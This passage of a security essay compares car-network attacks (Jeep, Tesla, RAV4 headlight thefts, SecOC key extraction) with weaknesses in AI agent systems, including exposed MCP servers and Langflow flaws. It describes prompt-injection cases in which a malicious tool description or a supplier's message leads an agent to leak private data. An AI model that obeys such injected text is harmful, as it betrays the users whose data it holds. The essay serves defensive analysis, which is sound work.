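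A program can also mistake a remote request for a local one. Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows, had a function that wrote MCP settings into the configuration files of programming tools on the same computer. The function was supposed to accept only local requests. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, a bulletin of 31 July 2026, lists a flaw that let a remote, logged-in user bypass this restriction. IBM classes the flaw as reliance on untrusted input in a security decision, so Langflow presumably determined where a request came from using something the sender could change.

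### Langflow's default settings

Langflow had more serious problems that autumn. IBM, which receives the project's vulnerability reports, published a bulletin covering four flaws on 28 October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), two of them were critical and could be exploited without an account. One let attackers bypass authentication, and the other let them run code on the server. They affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8.

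Langflow can offer its workflows to other AI applications as MCP tools. IBM reported that an attacker without credentials could run code through tool enumeration, the routine step in which a client requests a server's list of tools. An operator might reasonably have thought this step was harmless.

One of the four flaws was an incomplete fix to a control on automatic login. When automatic login is on, Langflow signs every visitor in as a superuser without asking for a password, which is convenient for a developer working alone on one computer. According to its description in Langflow's code, the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments", yet it was on by default in version 1.12.8. Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, fixed the flaws and turned automatic login off by default. IBM did not say whether servers where it was already off were vulnerable,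 so the setting may not explain all of the exposure.

A different default had caused a similar problem in August. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes a function that determined which MCP connections needed a key. The function did not require a key when the authentication setting was "none", which was the default, so some unauthenticated callers received the superuser's rights on servers with the MCP Composer component enabled. The flaw also resulted from an incomplete fix of an earlier problem.

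Connections between agents had a similar weakness. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a flaw in Langflow's public A2A endpoint, the address other agents use to contact it. A remote attacker could run code if the operator had enabled A2A and published an agent workflow that required no authentication.

Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on 1 September that attackers were using an earlier Langflow flaw to run code on servers without logging in. At the end of October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed six Langflow flaws as exploited, but neither of October's critical flaws was among them, according to The Hacker News.

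Langflow's automatic login closely resembles the Jeep's D-Bus. Both systems had a way to authenticate callers, and both came with settings that let callers skip it. But Fiat Chrysler itself connected the Jeep to the outside by selling it with a cellular connection, whereas Langflow's users install it on servers themselves. The second premise therefore needs adjusting for agents, because the person who ends the isolation is often a customer, who may not know that the developers were counting on it.

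### How many MCP servers were open to strangers

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues, from Fudan University and Central South University in China, published the most useful count of open MCP servers. They found 28,715 distinct candidates through two search engines that index devices on the internet. They sent each candidate the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server would. Two researchers then reviewed a random 100 of these and found one that was not an MCP server.

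Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. Another 29% relied on a fixed token or key. The remaining 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets users log in and give an application limited access to an account.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations that did not seem to contain sensitive data. But one belonged to a company's customer management system, and anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant the server to be internal and had left out authentication by mistake. A single case cannot show how common such mistakes are, but this one fits both premises well.

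The 40% figure is approximate. The researchers counted servers by address and port, so they counted a service more than once if it ran at several addresses. They examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely and set aside 387 as duplicates. If open servers are duplicated at a different rate, the share of distinct services that are open would not be 40%. The researchers also found 32 servers that advertised OAuth but required no authentication, so the count of open servers is probably slightly low.

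A larger limitation is that these search engines cover only the public internet. They miss servers that are open to everyone on an office or carrier network. The Jeep's D-Bus service would not have appeared in such a scan.

Padilla used a wider range of sources, eleven in all, including software registries and MCP directories. In four runs during July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers and tested 414, and 91.8% of those tested had no OAuth. A server without OAuth may still authenticate clients with a fixed key. About 70% of Zhou and colleagues' servers also lacked OAuth. The two figures may differ because the sources differ, or because servers open to strangers are easier to test.

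Padilla also counted 687 tools on the confirmed servers that could run system commands and had no access controls. Valasek and Miller used the same kind of function to take over the Jeep's head unit. The servers are exposed partly because popular hosting platforms make it easy to put one online, giving each new service a public web address and leaving authentication to the developer. Of the servers that Padilla confirmed in the third run, 41.6% had disappeared about 72 hours later, so any count describes only the few days when it was made. The total is also uncertain, as Padilla cites the scanning company Censys for more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026, well above the number that either study confirmed.

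*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security census of 14,353 MCP servers, gives a much lower rate. The most common problem was a group of settings that expose a server to the network without authentication. One of these makes a server accept connections from every network its computer has joined, as eight of the nine services on the Jeep's head unit did. The scan flagged nearly one server in ten for these settings, and about 71% of the flags were correct, so the adjusted estimate is 6.8%. This is compatible with the 40% figure because the census also covered servers with no remote address, which people run on their own computers, while Zhou and colleagues counted only servers that were already answering on the public internet. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how often MCP software comes with unsafe settings, and the higher one is better for estimating how many of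 the servers now online are open.

### Channels built for outsiders

None of these counts distinguish servers left open by mistake from those opened on purpose, and this is the main weakness of the Jeep as a precedent. The engineers who developed the CAN bus meant it to be closed. Nobody outside a car had a legitimate reason to send a message to its brakes or call a function in its navigation software over D-Bus, so any outsider who could do so had found a fault.

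Many agent channels exist so that outsiders can use them. The fish supplier in the earlier example publishes a card for its agent so that restaurants it has never dealt with can place orders. The first premise is false for such a channel because its designers never assumed isolation, and the second does not apply. How well the Jeep works as a precedent therefore depends on the deployment.

Like D-Bus as its programmers presumably imagined it, a local server is a channel between programs on one machine, in this case the user's own computer. The Jeep precedent applies when outsiders can reach that channel, as they could with MCP Inspector. A server that exchanges text directly with the AI application is much better protected, because it has no network service for a stranger to find. It remains exposed only to whatever the application reads.

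Company-internal servers are the closest match to the Jeep. They typically have a private address on an office network. Visitors' phones, contractors' laptops and any machine that an intruder has already taken over are also on that network, though the people who run the servers may regard everyone on it as a colleague. Another department or a cloud provider may control the settings that determine which of these devices can reach a server. The server's developers then depend on whoever controls those settings, as the Jeep depended on Sprint. A change elsewhere, or a mistake like the one that exposed the 5,000 customer records, could expose the server without anyone touching it.

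Developers of public servers, like those of online shops, know that strangers will connect and can plan for it. Some have good reason to skip authentication, since users don't need to be identified to get a weather forecast. The danger is that the server's purpose may change. The NSA gives the example of a weather service that a developer deploys without restrictions and someone later adapts to handle sensitive data, such as information about users at a location. The Jeep became vulnerable when a new connection exposed an old channel, whereas in the NSA's example the connection stays the same and the risk comes from the new data.

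Remote servers, including public ones, may also become a larger share of the total. Zhou and colleagues read Anthropic's recent guidance as a shift toward using MCP mainly to reach remote services, with applications handling many local tasks by other means. If developers follow that guidance, the assumption of isolation will apply to fewer MCP channels than it did in 2024.

A single agent system can include all of these deployments. The restaurant's stock server might be internal and the supplier's agent public, with an orchestrator that exchanges messages with both. The stock server has no outside connection, but it takes requests from the orchestrator, which reads outsiders' messages. The Jeep's head unit was in a position similar to the orchestrator's, with a cellular connection on one side and the CAN buses on the other.

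### Whether closing outside access would be enough

Closing outside access to the Jeep's D-Bus took almost no functionality away from drivers, since nobody outside the car needed it. If Fiat Chrysler had done this before it sold the cars, the attack would have failed at the first step, even with no authentication on D-Bus or the CAN bus.

It would not have been enough for cars in general. Checkoway and colleagues had broken into their sedan through its music player and phone connections, and a manufacturer cannot close those paths without removing the features. The manufacturer can only make the software that handles those connections safer and limit what an attacker can do after taking it over.

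For agents, closing outside access is the right response when a server is open by mistake. It would have kept strangers away from the customer records, and it causes little disruption because the server's real users are all inside. The NSA recommends that organisations run MCP servers locally when possible. This removes many of the paths that scans reveal, but it doesn't block outside content that arrives through a browser or an agent on the same machine. Developers whose copies of Inspector accepted no outside connections were still vulnerable to the websites they visited.

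Public agents can't use this remedy. If the fish supplier closed its agent to outsiders, the agent would receive no orders. The supplier has to accept messages from strangers, find out who they are when that matters, and limit what each of them can make the agent do.

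## Segmentation: gateways, network boundaries and permissions

A supplier whose agent takes orders from strangers has to limit what their messages can lead to. Segmentation is meant to do this and, according to the argument from precedent, would have prevented or limited the harm in the Jeep. The Jeep already had weak segmentation, which failed for a reason that also matters for agents.

### The boundary inside the Jeep's radio

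A gateway controls which messages may cross between two networks. It can hold back an attacker only if every path between the networks runs through it and the attacker cannot change its rules.

The Jeep's radio was connected to both of the car's CAN buses, with no separate gateway in between. Valasek and Miller remarked that nothing in the layout, such as a separate bus for the steering, would restrict messages sent from the radio. They listed the radio as "Not a Bridge", presumably because it did not relay messages from one bus to the other, but an attacker who controlled it could reach both buses without a relay.

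The only boundary left was the chip that sent CAN messages for the radio's main processor. That processor could replace the chip's software, so it could change the rules that were supposed to restrict it.

A chip that rejected the modified software would probably have confined the attackers to the radio and its own functions. Segmentation would therefore have limited the harm without preventing the break-in.

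### The Tesla gateway and code signing

In September 2016 Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, took remote control of a Tesla Model S, both parked and moving. Unlike the Jeep, the Tesla had a separate gateway computer between its central touchscreen and its CAN buses. *Free-Fall* (Nie, Liu and Du, 2017) describes how the team got past it.

The attack began with the car's web browser. Many Teslas had saved a Wi-Fi network that the company provided at charging stations and body shops, and joined it automatically. By imitating this network, the researchers could direct the browser to their own page. They then exploited flaws in the outdated browser, followed by a well-known flaw in the operating system, to take full control of the touchscreen computer.

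The Tesla's gateway checked new software before running it, but only with a checksum, which, like CAN's, used no secret. The researchers altered the software, calculated a matching checksum and installed the result from the touchscreen's side. Miller later wrote that the gateways in both cars did no verification of new code. That isn't quite right for the Tesla, and the difference matters because an engineer could mistake a checksum for protection against forgery.

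The Tesla's gateway relayed messages between buses, including speed readings that stopped some ECUs from acting on certain commands while the car was moving. Once the researchers controlled the gateway, they could change its relay list to block those readings, which let them open the trunk at high speed. Miller and Valasek could send false messages from the Jeep's radio but could not block genuine ones this way. A compromised gateway can therefore be more dangerous than having no gateway.

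Tesla responded within ten days with an update that fixed the flaws and introduced code signing. The manufacturer signs its software with a private key that it keeps secret. The car holds a matching public key that can verify signatures but not create them, so an attacker who copies everything stored in the car still cannot sign a modified version. The gateway checks the signature on the updating program before running it, and that program then checks the software for each ECU. Nie and colleagues attribute this arrangement to the ECUs' small size, which makes it hard for them to check signatures themselves. The ECUs therefore depended on the gateway to reject forged software.

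Less than a year later, the same team got past the gateway again. In July 2017, Keen Security Lab announced a second complete attack on Tesla's latest software in *New Car Hacking Research* (2017). Auto Connected Car News' *Tesla X Hacked & Patched* (2017) quotes the team's statement that it had bypassed the code signing, and adds that Tesla had sent out patches that month. The attack used several previously unknown flaws in different components, according to the summary of the team's later conference talk, *Over-the-Air* (2018).

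This qualifies Miller's view that a signature check would probably have ended the Jeep project. It might well have stopped two researchers who had already spent weeks on the chip. But code signing did not stop a larger effort against Tesla, so it makes an attack harder without ruling it out.

Both cars support a general rule that nobody should be able to change a boundary from its untrusted side. The rule covers the boundary's software, settings, passwords and lists of permitted messages. Updates may still arrive through the untrusted side, as they often must in a car, provided nothing on that side can forge them.

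A gateway can follow its rules and still let too much through. Tesla's gateway was designed to turn certain messages from the touchscreen's network into CAN messages. Researchers could imitate those messages to open the trunk, at least in some conditions, without altering the gateway.

### Fiat Chrysler's secure gateway and the repair dispute

Fiat Chrysler began adding a separate gateway to its cars with the 2018 model year. AutoAuth (2024), which registers independent repairers' equipment for use with the gateway, calls it a firewall. The gateway separates the vehicle's internal network from the radio and the diagnostic connector, and passes only commands on an approved list. According to Vehicle Service Pros' *Having trouble communicating with certain 2018 vehicles?* (2018), about half of the company's 2018 models and nearly 90% of its 2019 vehicles had one.

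Such a gateway would probably have kept the 2015 attackers from reaching the brakes. A reprogrammed chip in the radio could still have sent any message, but each message would have had to pass through the gateway. The most dangerous messages were diagnostic commands, which the gateway blocks from unidentified users. The protection would have depended on what the approved list allowed and on whether an attacker could reprogram the gateway from the radio's side.

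The gateway also blocked people who had good reasons to send diagnostic commands. Previously, anyone who knew how could use a car's diagnostic services. Without authenticating, mechanics can still read diagnostic data but cannot even clear a fault code, according to FenderBender's *TEXA updates to AutoAuth certification for FCA Secure Gateway Access* (2023). To do more, an independent repairer needs a registered tool whose maker has signed an agreement with Fiat Chrysler. The tool must also authenticate through a server linked to the company's systems.

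Registration costs a shop with up to five employees $50 a year. AutoAuth's *SGW FAQ* (2024) adds that once a car is unlocked, the diagnostic tool can do everything it could on cars without the gateway. So the direct burden on shops is small. But independent repairers compete with Fiat Chrysler's dealers, and the gateway let the company set the terms on which those repairers could work on its cars.

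Two repair chains, ATU and Carglass, challenged similar conditions in a German court. Loyens & Loeff's *European Court of Justice rules on access to vehicle data* lists the conditions as registration, a personal login to the manufacturer's server and a paid subscription. The manufacturer argued that it needed these conditions for cybersecurity. The repairers replied that the conditions had no basis in EU vehicle law, put them at a disadvantage against authorised repairers and raised costs for consumers.

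The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 5 October 2023 that manufacturers must give the repairers read and write access through the diagnostic connector, with no restrictions beyond those in EU law, as Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice Facilitates Access to Vehicle Data* (2023) explains. The German court then ruled for the repairers in full, according to *Cologne Regional Court decides* (2024) by Osborne Clarke, the law firm that represented them.

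Noerr's *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways* reports that people took the ruling to forbid any security measure that made independent access even slightly harder. AFCAR, an alliance that campaigns for independent repairers, had publicly asked for less than that. It wanted legislation that would let manufacturers protect security-critical functions while legitimate businesses kept effective access.

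*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026), in force since June 2026, is meant to strike such a balance by allowing stricter checks for work with greater possible consequences. Manufacturers may not require authentication for reading fault codes. They may authenticate the repair business when the work changes something in the vehicle, and usually the individual employee when it involves reprogramming. Credentials for making changes may expire after 24 hours, while others must last at least 30 days. Manufacturers may not charge for access through the car's own connections, or restrict independent repairers more than their own dealers. Noerr expects further disputes over whether particular gateways stay within these limits.

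The litigation concerned who controlled the boundary and on what terms, not whether it kept attackers out. Operators of agent systems face a similar problem, because every boundary they add can also block legitimate work. The Commission's approach, with light checks for readers and stricter ones for people who make lasting changes, would also suit many agent tools.

### Limits on where a tool server runs

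An agent system can have boundaries around the program that provides a tool, on the path that tool calls take, and in the permissions each tool receives.

Boundaries around the program are the most established kind, since they apply to any software. Under the heading "Design for boundaries", the NSA advises organisations to place agents, plugins, models and end users in different trust zones, each with its own controls, and to group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. Tools that use public data, such as a weather tool, can share a zone, while tools that handle health records or financial information belong in a separate zone with explicit access controls.

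A sandbox can enforce this division on a single computer by having the operating system restrict which files, network connections and system functions a program may use. The NSA recommends sandboxing every tool and explicitly denying MCP processes access to any sensitive files or internal networks they don't need. It also recommends sending outgoing connections through a filter that allows only listed destinations. Someone who takes over a tool can then reach fewer files and networks and has fewer ways to send stolen data out.

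These measures would reduce the damage from exposed servers whose tools run system commands for any caller. In a well-built sandbox, a stranger's commands would affect the tool and its own files but not the rest of the machine. This part of the Jeep precedent applies almost unchanged to MCP servers, because limiting what a compromised program can reach works much the same way there as in a car radio.

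The rule about untrusted sides also applies to sandboxes, which give little protection if the program inside can edit their settings. Langflow had a related weakness. The flaw in its local-only function for writing MCP settings presumably let a remote user change which tool servers a developer's programs connected to.

Sandboxes also restrict useful work. A coding agent needs to read the project's files, run its tests and often download software libraries. If the operator permits all this, the sandbox blocks much less, though it can still protect the developer's other files.

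### Gateways for tool calls

An agent gateway is a program that every tool call must pass through on its way to a server. Dhamsania (2026) writes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that a gateway can apply the same rules to every server, whereas without one, consistency depends on each server's developer. Dhamsania thinks checks on each server suit a single internal tool, and recommends a gateway for anything beyond a handful of servers.

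Dhamsania reports that Microsoft recommends using such a gateway to reject any call that lacks a valid token issued for the call's destination. Microsoft also recommends keeping a register of each tool's approved definition alongside the gateway, so that the operator notices if a definition changes.

The register matters because an MCP server can change its tools after a user has approved them. The NSA warns that such changes often take effect without anyone's consent. It describes a demonstration in which a malicious server advertised a harmless instruction at installation, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. This resembles the fault in the Jeep's chip, because the user's approval is the boundary and the server on the other side can change what the user approved.

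A register of approved definitions is not equivalent to code signing, though. A signature shows that an update came from the holder of the key. Comparing a definition with the register shows only that it has changed, so someone has to decide whether the change is an improvement or an attack. The comparison also misses a server that keeps its description but changes its behaviour.

Dhamsania overstates the NSA's support in writing that it and Microsoft independently recommend a layer in front of every server. In its guidance, the NSA mentions proxies and firewalls as ways to add controls, but describes security proxies designed for MCP as limited and still maturing. It writes that they "may offer partial mitigations" and that organisations should be careful with them when handling sensitive data. The Tesla case suggests another reason for care, because a gateway that handles every call, and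 perhaps the credentials for every server, is a more valuable target than any one of those servers.

A gateway also protects only the traffic that passes through it. A developer who connects an assistant directly to a new server bypasses the gateway, and the operator may not notice. The operator can block such connections on the company's network, but this is harder on a personal laptop.

Even on the paths it covers, the gateway can check which agent is calling, which tool it is calling and whether the values have the right format, but not where the instruction behind the call came from. A request to read a customer's file looks the same whether the agent is following the user or a prompt injection in an email.

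### Permissions and the GitHub MCP server

Permissions can limit the damage when a call looks legitimate but isn't. GitHub stores developers' code and documents in public and private repositories, and its MCP server lets an agent work with them. According to the NSA, users gave the server's tools blanket access to act on their behalf. The tools could therefore read and write across a user's public and private repositories, though a task might have required access to only one.

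As a result, malicious or compromised tools could read sensitive material in a private repository and publish it in a public one without the user noticing. A network boundary would not have prevented this, because the agent needed its connection to GitHub for ordinary work. A stricter login would not have helped either, since the user had granted the access. The missing protection was a boundary between the user's own repositories.

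The danger came from combining two permissions that are each ordinary for a coding agent, reading private repositories and writing to public ones. An agent that can do both in the same session can copy private material into a public repository. Giving the reading and writing tools separate permissions would not help if the agent held both. Limiting the agent to one repository per task would close this path, as would blocking it from publishing whenever it can read private files.

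An MCP server can reject a call that exceeds a token's permissions, but the protocol does little to ensure that those permissions are narrow. The NSA found that implementations with authentication often lacked role-based rules, such as separate rights to create, read, update and delete. It also said that MCP gives components no way to exchange role-based permissions when they connect, which makes boundaries between tasks harder to enforce or verify.

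Dhamsania describes a stricter practice at Microsoft, which issues short-lived tokens with minimal permissions even for internal traffic. The company's guidance warns against granting full access to a mailbox when read-only access is enough. Because anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, narrow permissions and early expiry also limit what a thief can do with one.

Restricting an agent's access burdens the user, much as the secure gateway burdened repairers. A bug in one repository may have its cause in another, so an agent restricted to the first must stop and ask for more access. Users who get such requests all day may start approving them without reading them, or go back to granting full access at the start. The EU's distinctions for car repairs suggest a compromise in which an agent can read harmless data without approval but always needs approval to publish or delete something.

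### How one agent joins separate segments

An MCP host combines the results from all its servers in one model's input, and the model uses that combined text to choose its next tool call. The architecture is therefore less segmented than it appears, even though each server has a separate client.

In the NSA's example of a tool that changed after approval, the user had connected an assistant to a trusted server with access to the user's WhatsApp messages and to a second server that belonged to the attacker. The attacker's server had no direct access to the messages, and the two servers were linked only through the assistant. But the model read the attacker's tool description, and the wording led the client to expose messages from the trusted server without the user's approval.

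The Jeep's radio was in a similar position between two networks, but it wasn't designed to carry arbitrary messages between them. Valasek and Miller had to spend weeks rewriting a chip's firmware to make it do so. An agent routinely takes material from one tool and uses it with another, so an attacker doesn't have to reprogram anything.

Messages to AI agents are also harder to filter. A car's gateway can block brake commands from the radio because a CAN frame's identifier normally shows the type of message. Ordinary language has no such label. A fish supplier's message might contain a price for salmon and a request to include current stock levels in the reply "so that we can plan the delivery". Both arrive as text through the same permitted channel.

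If the orchestrator complies, it reads the stock server and writes to the supplier, and it has permission to do both. The stock server's sandbox is intact, and a gateway would allow both calls. But the supplier learns that the restaurant has almost no salmon left and can raise the price. Stopping this would require tracking where information came from and where it may go, which ordinary gateways and permissions do not do.

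It is less clear how quickly the risk grows with each added server. Dhamsania cites a test by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time against an agent connected to five servers. The article doesn't specify the kinds of attack or give the success rate for a single server, so we can't tell how much of the risk came from connecting several.

### Separate agents with separate permissions

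One reply is that the restaurant could split the connections between two agents. A purchasing agent would exchange messages with suppliers but have no access to the stock server, and a stock agent would read the figures but never see outside text. A dishonest supplier could still mislead the purchasing agent, but that agent would have no stock figures to reveal.

This applies the NSA's advice on data zones to models as well as tools. The NSA also advises against letting a privileged model blindly accept data from a component that deals with users. The separation works only if the agents pass each other very little. If the purchasing agent forwards the supplier's whole message, the stock agent still reads text written by an outsider.

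A stricter design would let the agents exchange only a short form containing a product chosen from a fixed list, a quantity, a price and a delivery date. A gateway could check that form much as it checks a CAN frame, because every field has a fixed meaning and no field can hold an instruction. The supplier could still enter a false price, but could not ask for the stock figures.

The restaurant would lose some of the benefit of using a language model. Suppose the supplier has no salmon and offers trout at a discount if the restaurant takes it today. The form has no field for this, and the purchasing agent doesn't know whether the menu can change or whether there is already trout in the freezer. The agent has to decline or ask the manager, who wanted the assistant to handle the order. The builder could add a comments field, but then the supplier could write instructions in it.

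Separate agents also need more channels between them, and each channel needs its own permissions and sender checks. For a small restaurant, the extra work might cost more than an occasional bad price. The restaurant could instead keep one agent with access to everything and have the manager read each message before it goes to a supplier. A hospital whose agents read patients' records and also correspond with outside companies has much more to lose, so it has a stronger reason to accept less capable agents.

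## Message authentication: proving who sent a message

Segmentation limits which messages can cross a boundary, but a receiver may still need to know who sent the ones that do. The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that message authentication would also have prevented or limited the harm in the Jeep. Carmakers have since added it to some models, so there is now evidence of what it stops and how people get around it.

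### Authentication codes and counters

A message authentication code is a string of bits that a sender calculates from a message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, repeats the calculation on the message that arrived, and compares the two codes. If someone altered the message or wrote it without the key, the codes will almost certainly differ, and the receiver discards the message. CAN's checksum works in much the same way, but without a secret key.

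An authentication code alone does not prevent replay. Someone could record a genuine command to unlock the doors and send it again later, along with its code, without knowing the key. The sender therefore includes a counter in the calculation and increases it with every message, so the receiver can reject old messages.

The car industry's scheme for authenticating messages is Secure Onboard Communication, or SecOC. It comes from AUTOSAR, an alliance of carmakers and suppliers that writes common software standards. The change history in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2022) dates the first release to October 2014, about nine months before *Wired* published its story and too late to be used in a 2014 Cherokee.

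AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) sets out the steps for authenticating a message. Suppose a parking-assist ECU needs to send a steering command and its counter is at 1,042. The ECU joins a 16-bit message-type identifier, the command and the full counter, then runs them through a standard algorithm with the secret key. The result is 128 bits, twice what a CAN frame can hold, so the ECU keeps only the first 24 bits as the code. It sends the command, the last eight bits of the counter and the code, then increases the counter to 1,043.

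The last eight bits of 1,042 stand for 18. The steering ECU keeps its own record of the counter, so it can work out the full number from those eight bits, calculate the code and act on the command if the result matches the code in the frame. If an attacker records the frame and replays it when the count has reached 1,050, the ECU works out the full number as 1,298, the next one with the same last eight bits. The code it calculates for 1,298 does not match the recorded one, so it drops the frame.

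### Half a frame for security

The code takes up 24 bits and the shortened counter eight, which together fill half of the eight bytes in a CAN frame. This split is one of three standard profiles in the specification. The profile AUTOSAR prescribes for CAN uses a 28-bit code and four bits of the counter, so it also leaves four bytes for data.

Short codes are easier to guess. An attacker who fills in a 24-bit code at random has one chance in about 16.8 million of getting it right. At 100 tries a second, the average time to a success is:

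16,777,216 ÷ 100 ≈ 168,000 seconds ≈ 47 hours

With the 28-bit code it is about 31 days.

These times depend heavily on the rate of guessing. A CAN bus running at 500,000 bits a second, a common speed in cars, can carry roughly 4,000 full frames a second. An attacker who used all of that capacity would need only about 70 minutes on average to guess a 24-bit code, if the receiver checked every frame. But the flood would crowd out the car's normal traffic, so it would be easy to notice. Engineers can also configure a receiver to test each frame against several counter values, in case it has missed some messages, and every extra test gives a forger another chance.

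A lucky guess gets only one frame accepted, which might be enough to unlock a door, but holding the steering wheel to one side takes a steady stream of messages. The risk is greater for an attacker who can reach many cars at once, as Valasek and Miller could. Someone making 100 guesses a second on each of 1,000 cars would succeed on one of them about every three minutes.

AUTOSAR cites the US standards agency NIST as saying that codes of 64 bits or more generally give enough protection against guessing. A 64-bit code would fill the whole frame. Engineers can put the code in a separate frame, but then each protected message takes two frames. CAN FD, a newer version of the bus, eases the problem in cars that have it because it allows up to 64 bytes of data per frame.

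The specification also has an optional setting that lets a receiver accept messages that failed the check. This setting may help engineers during development, but a manufacturer that left it on in cars it sold would recreate the problem with the Jeep's D-Bus, where authentication was optional.

### Which forged Jeep messages would have failed

Once Valasek and Miller had replaced the software on the radio's CAN chip, they could imitate any other ECU. Authentication codes would have made many of their messages useless. The radio did not need to report the engine's speed or steer the car into a parking space, so its chip would not have needed the keys for those messages. The instrument panel could then have rejected the false rev counter reading, and the steering ECU the false parking commands.

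This assumes that the manufacturer used different keys for different messages and gave each ECU only the keys it needed. A single key for the whole car would be simpler to manage, but then the radio's chip could have produced a valid code for any message.

Even with separate keys, a chip that attackers have taken over can still send any message it was allowed to send before. Codes would not have blocked the climate-control messages, because sending those was part of the radio's job. Some chips keep their keys in protected hardware that ordinary software can't read, but the software can still get codes from that hardware, and modified software may be able to as well. A valid code shows that a message came from a holder of the key, not that the holder was running the manufacturer's software. Code signing, Miller's main recommendation, addresses that problem.

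The commands that killed the engine and disabled the brakes are harder to authenticate because they were diagnostic messages. AUTOSAR's change history first lists secured diagnostic communication in the November 2016 version. A car built to the first version might therefore have rejected a forged speed reading but still carried out a forged command to bleed the brakes. To protect diagnostic messages, a manufacturer has to issue keys or logins for repairers' equipment, which raises the same dispute over access as Fiat Chrysler's secure gateway.

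Authentication codes also can't guarantee that a genuine message arrives. An attacker with access to the bus can block it by flooding the bus with high-priority frames. *CAN security* also describes attacks that bypass the normal frame format and disturb the signal with carefully timed electrical pulses, making the system behave in ways its designers did not anticipate.

Authentication on the CAN bus would not have kept the attackers out of the radio either. Authentication on D-Bus probably would have prevented the attack, because it began with anonymous D-Bus calls over Sprint's network. The fourth premise is therefore stronger for D-Bus than for CAN, where authentication would only have limited the harm.

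### Thefts through the headlight wiring

Car thieves have since used unauthenticated CAN messages to steal cars. On 24 April 2022 Ian Tabor, a car security researcher in London, found that someone had tampered with the front bumper and left headlight of his Toyota RAV4 in what looked like vandalism, according to Dark Reading's *Cybercriminals ‘CAN’ steal your car, using novel IoT hack*. It happened again three months later, and the car was stolen a couple of days after that. Tabor's friend Ken Tindell, a specialist in automotive networks, published an explanation of the theft in April 2023, which CTFIoT has reproduced.

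The thieves had reached the car's wiring through the headlight. One of the RAV4's CAN buses connected the headlight to the ECU that receives the wireless key's signal. As *Thieves Going Through Headlights to Steal Cars* explains, a device attached to this bus sent forged messages reporting that the car had recognised a valid key. A gateway copied the messages to a second bus, where the engine's ECU accepted them and switched off the immobiliser.

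A modern car uses cryptography to check that its key is genuine. The thieves bypassed that check by forging the message that reported its result. The gateway did not block the forged message because it had to pass genuine messages of the same type. An authentication code on that one message would have stopped this method, provided the thieves' device did not have the secret key used to generate the code.

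The thefts also weaken the old objection that anyone with physical access had simpler ways to do harm than forging messages. These thieves could reach the wiring from outside a locked car, so forging messages was simpler for them.

PT Security's *PT-2023-22241 · Toyota · Toyota Rav4* (2023) records the flaw for 2021 RAV4s and rates its severity at 6.8 out of 10. Tindell did not think the weakness was specific to Toyota. It is unclear how many cars thieves have taken this way, but Autoblog's *Thieves Are Stealing Toyotas in Minutes Using a Simple Headlight Hack* (2025) reported in October that thieves were still using such devices on Toyota and Lexus models and that owners were turning to steering locks and other add-ons.

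Tindell told Dark Reading that car engineers are busy with wiring, reliability and cost, and are "not thinking ‘cyber, cyber, cyber’ all the time".

### The keys extracted from a Toyota

Some Toyotas of the same model year already had authentication codes. Toyota's *ECU Security Key Writing* (November 2020) states that certain replacement ECUs could not communicate on the car's network until someone had written a security key to them. It lists three 2021 models, including the RAV4 Prime, a plug-in version of the car that thieves were stealing. The revised bulletin lists nine models, up to the 2023 model year.

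Willem Melching and Greg Hogan obtained the RAV4 Prime's power steering unit to find out whether they could bypass SecOC, according to Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys From A 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024). Melching's *Extracting Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC) keys from a 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) describes how they ran their own code in the unit's bootloader, the program that starts the chip before its main software takes over. This let them read the keys and use them to send CAN messages that the car would accept.

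Melching and Hogan first needed a copy of the unit's software. In *My car, My keys*, they explain that they got it by fault injection, which means disturbing a chip while it runs so that it skips a protective step. Replacing a part and recording the key update would not have been enough to reveal the key.

Melching and Hogan wanted to make SecOC-equipped cars work with openpilot, not to steal them. Openpilot is an open-source driver assistance system that has to send its own steering commands, and Hogan works for comma.ai, the company behind it. They point out that SecOC blocks devices an owner has chosen to install as well as those an attacker adds.

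SecOC remains useful despite the extraction because each car has its own key. Someone who has extracted the keys from one RAV4 Prime has to repeat the process on the next, and a remote attacker could not use one car's keys on thousands of others. The method also does not work on every model, according to an owners' page titled *Toyota's Sword in Rock situation*.

However, the work exposed a weakness of shared keys. The steering unit mainly has to check commands, but the key it uses to check a code can also create one. Digital signatures, which Tesla used for its software updates, avoid this problem. The receiver holds a public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so an attacker who took the steering unit apart would find nothing useful for forging commands to it.

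AUTOSAR allows signatures in SecOC but recommends message authentication codes for small devices with a fixed set of participants. Codes offer the same level of security with much smaller keys. Engineers can also shorten a code, whereas a receiver needs the whole signature to check it. A common kind of signature is 64 bytes long, which would fill eight CAN frames.

No industry-wide count of cars with SecOC seems to exist for 2025 or 2026. Toyota, according to its bulletins, extended its security keys from three models to nine within a few years. In August 2026, contributors to the owners' page were examining a newer group of cars whose steering and brake messages contained what looked like counters and codes, but they could not yet tell whether the scheme was SecOC. Millions of older cars without such codes will stay on the road for years, and even in a car with SecOC, engineers decide which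 messages to protect.

### Encrypted connections, tokens and signatures

An agent's developer might call a connection "authenticated" because it is encrypted, because the client presents a token, or because the sender signs each message, but each of these proves something different.

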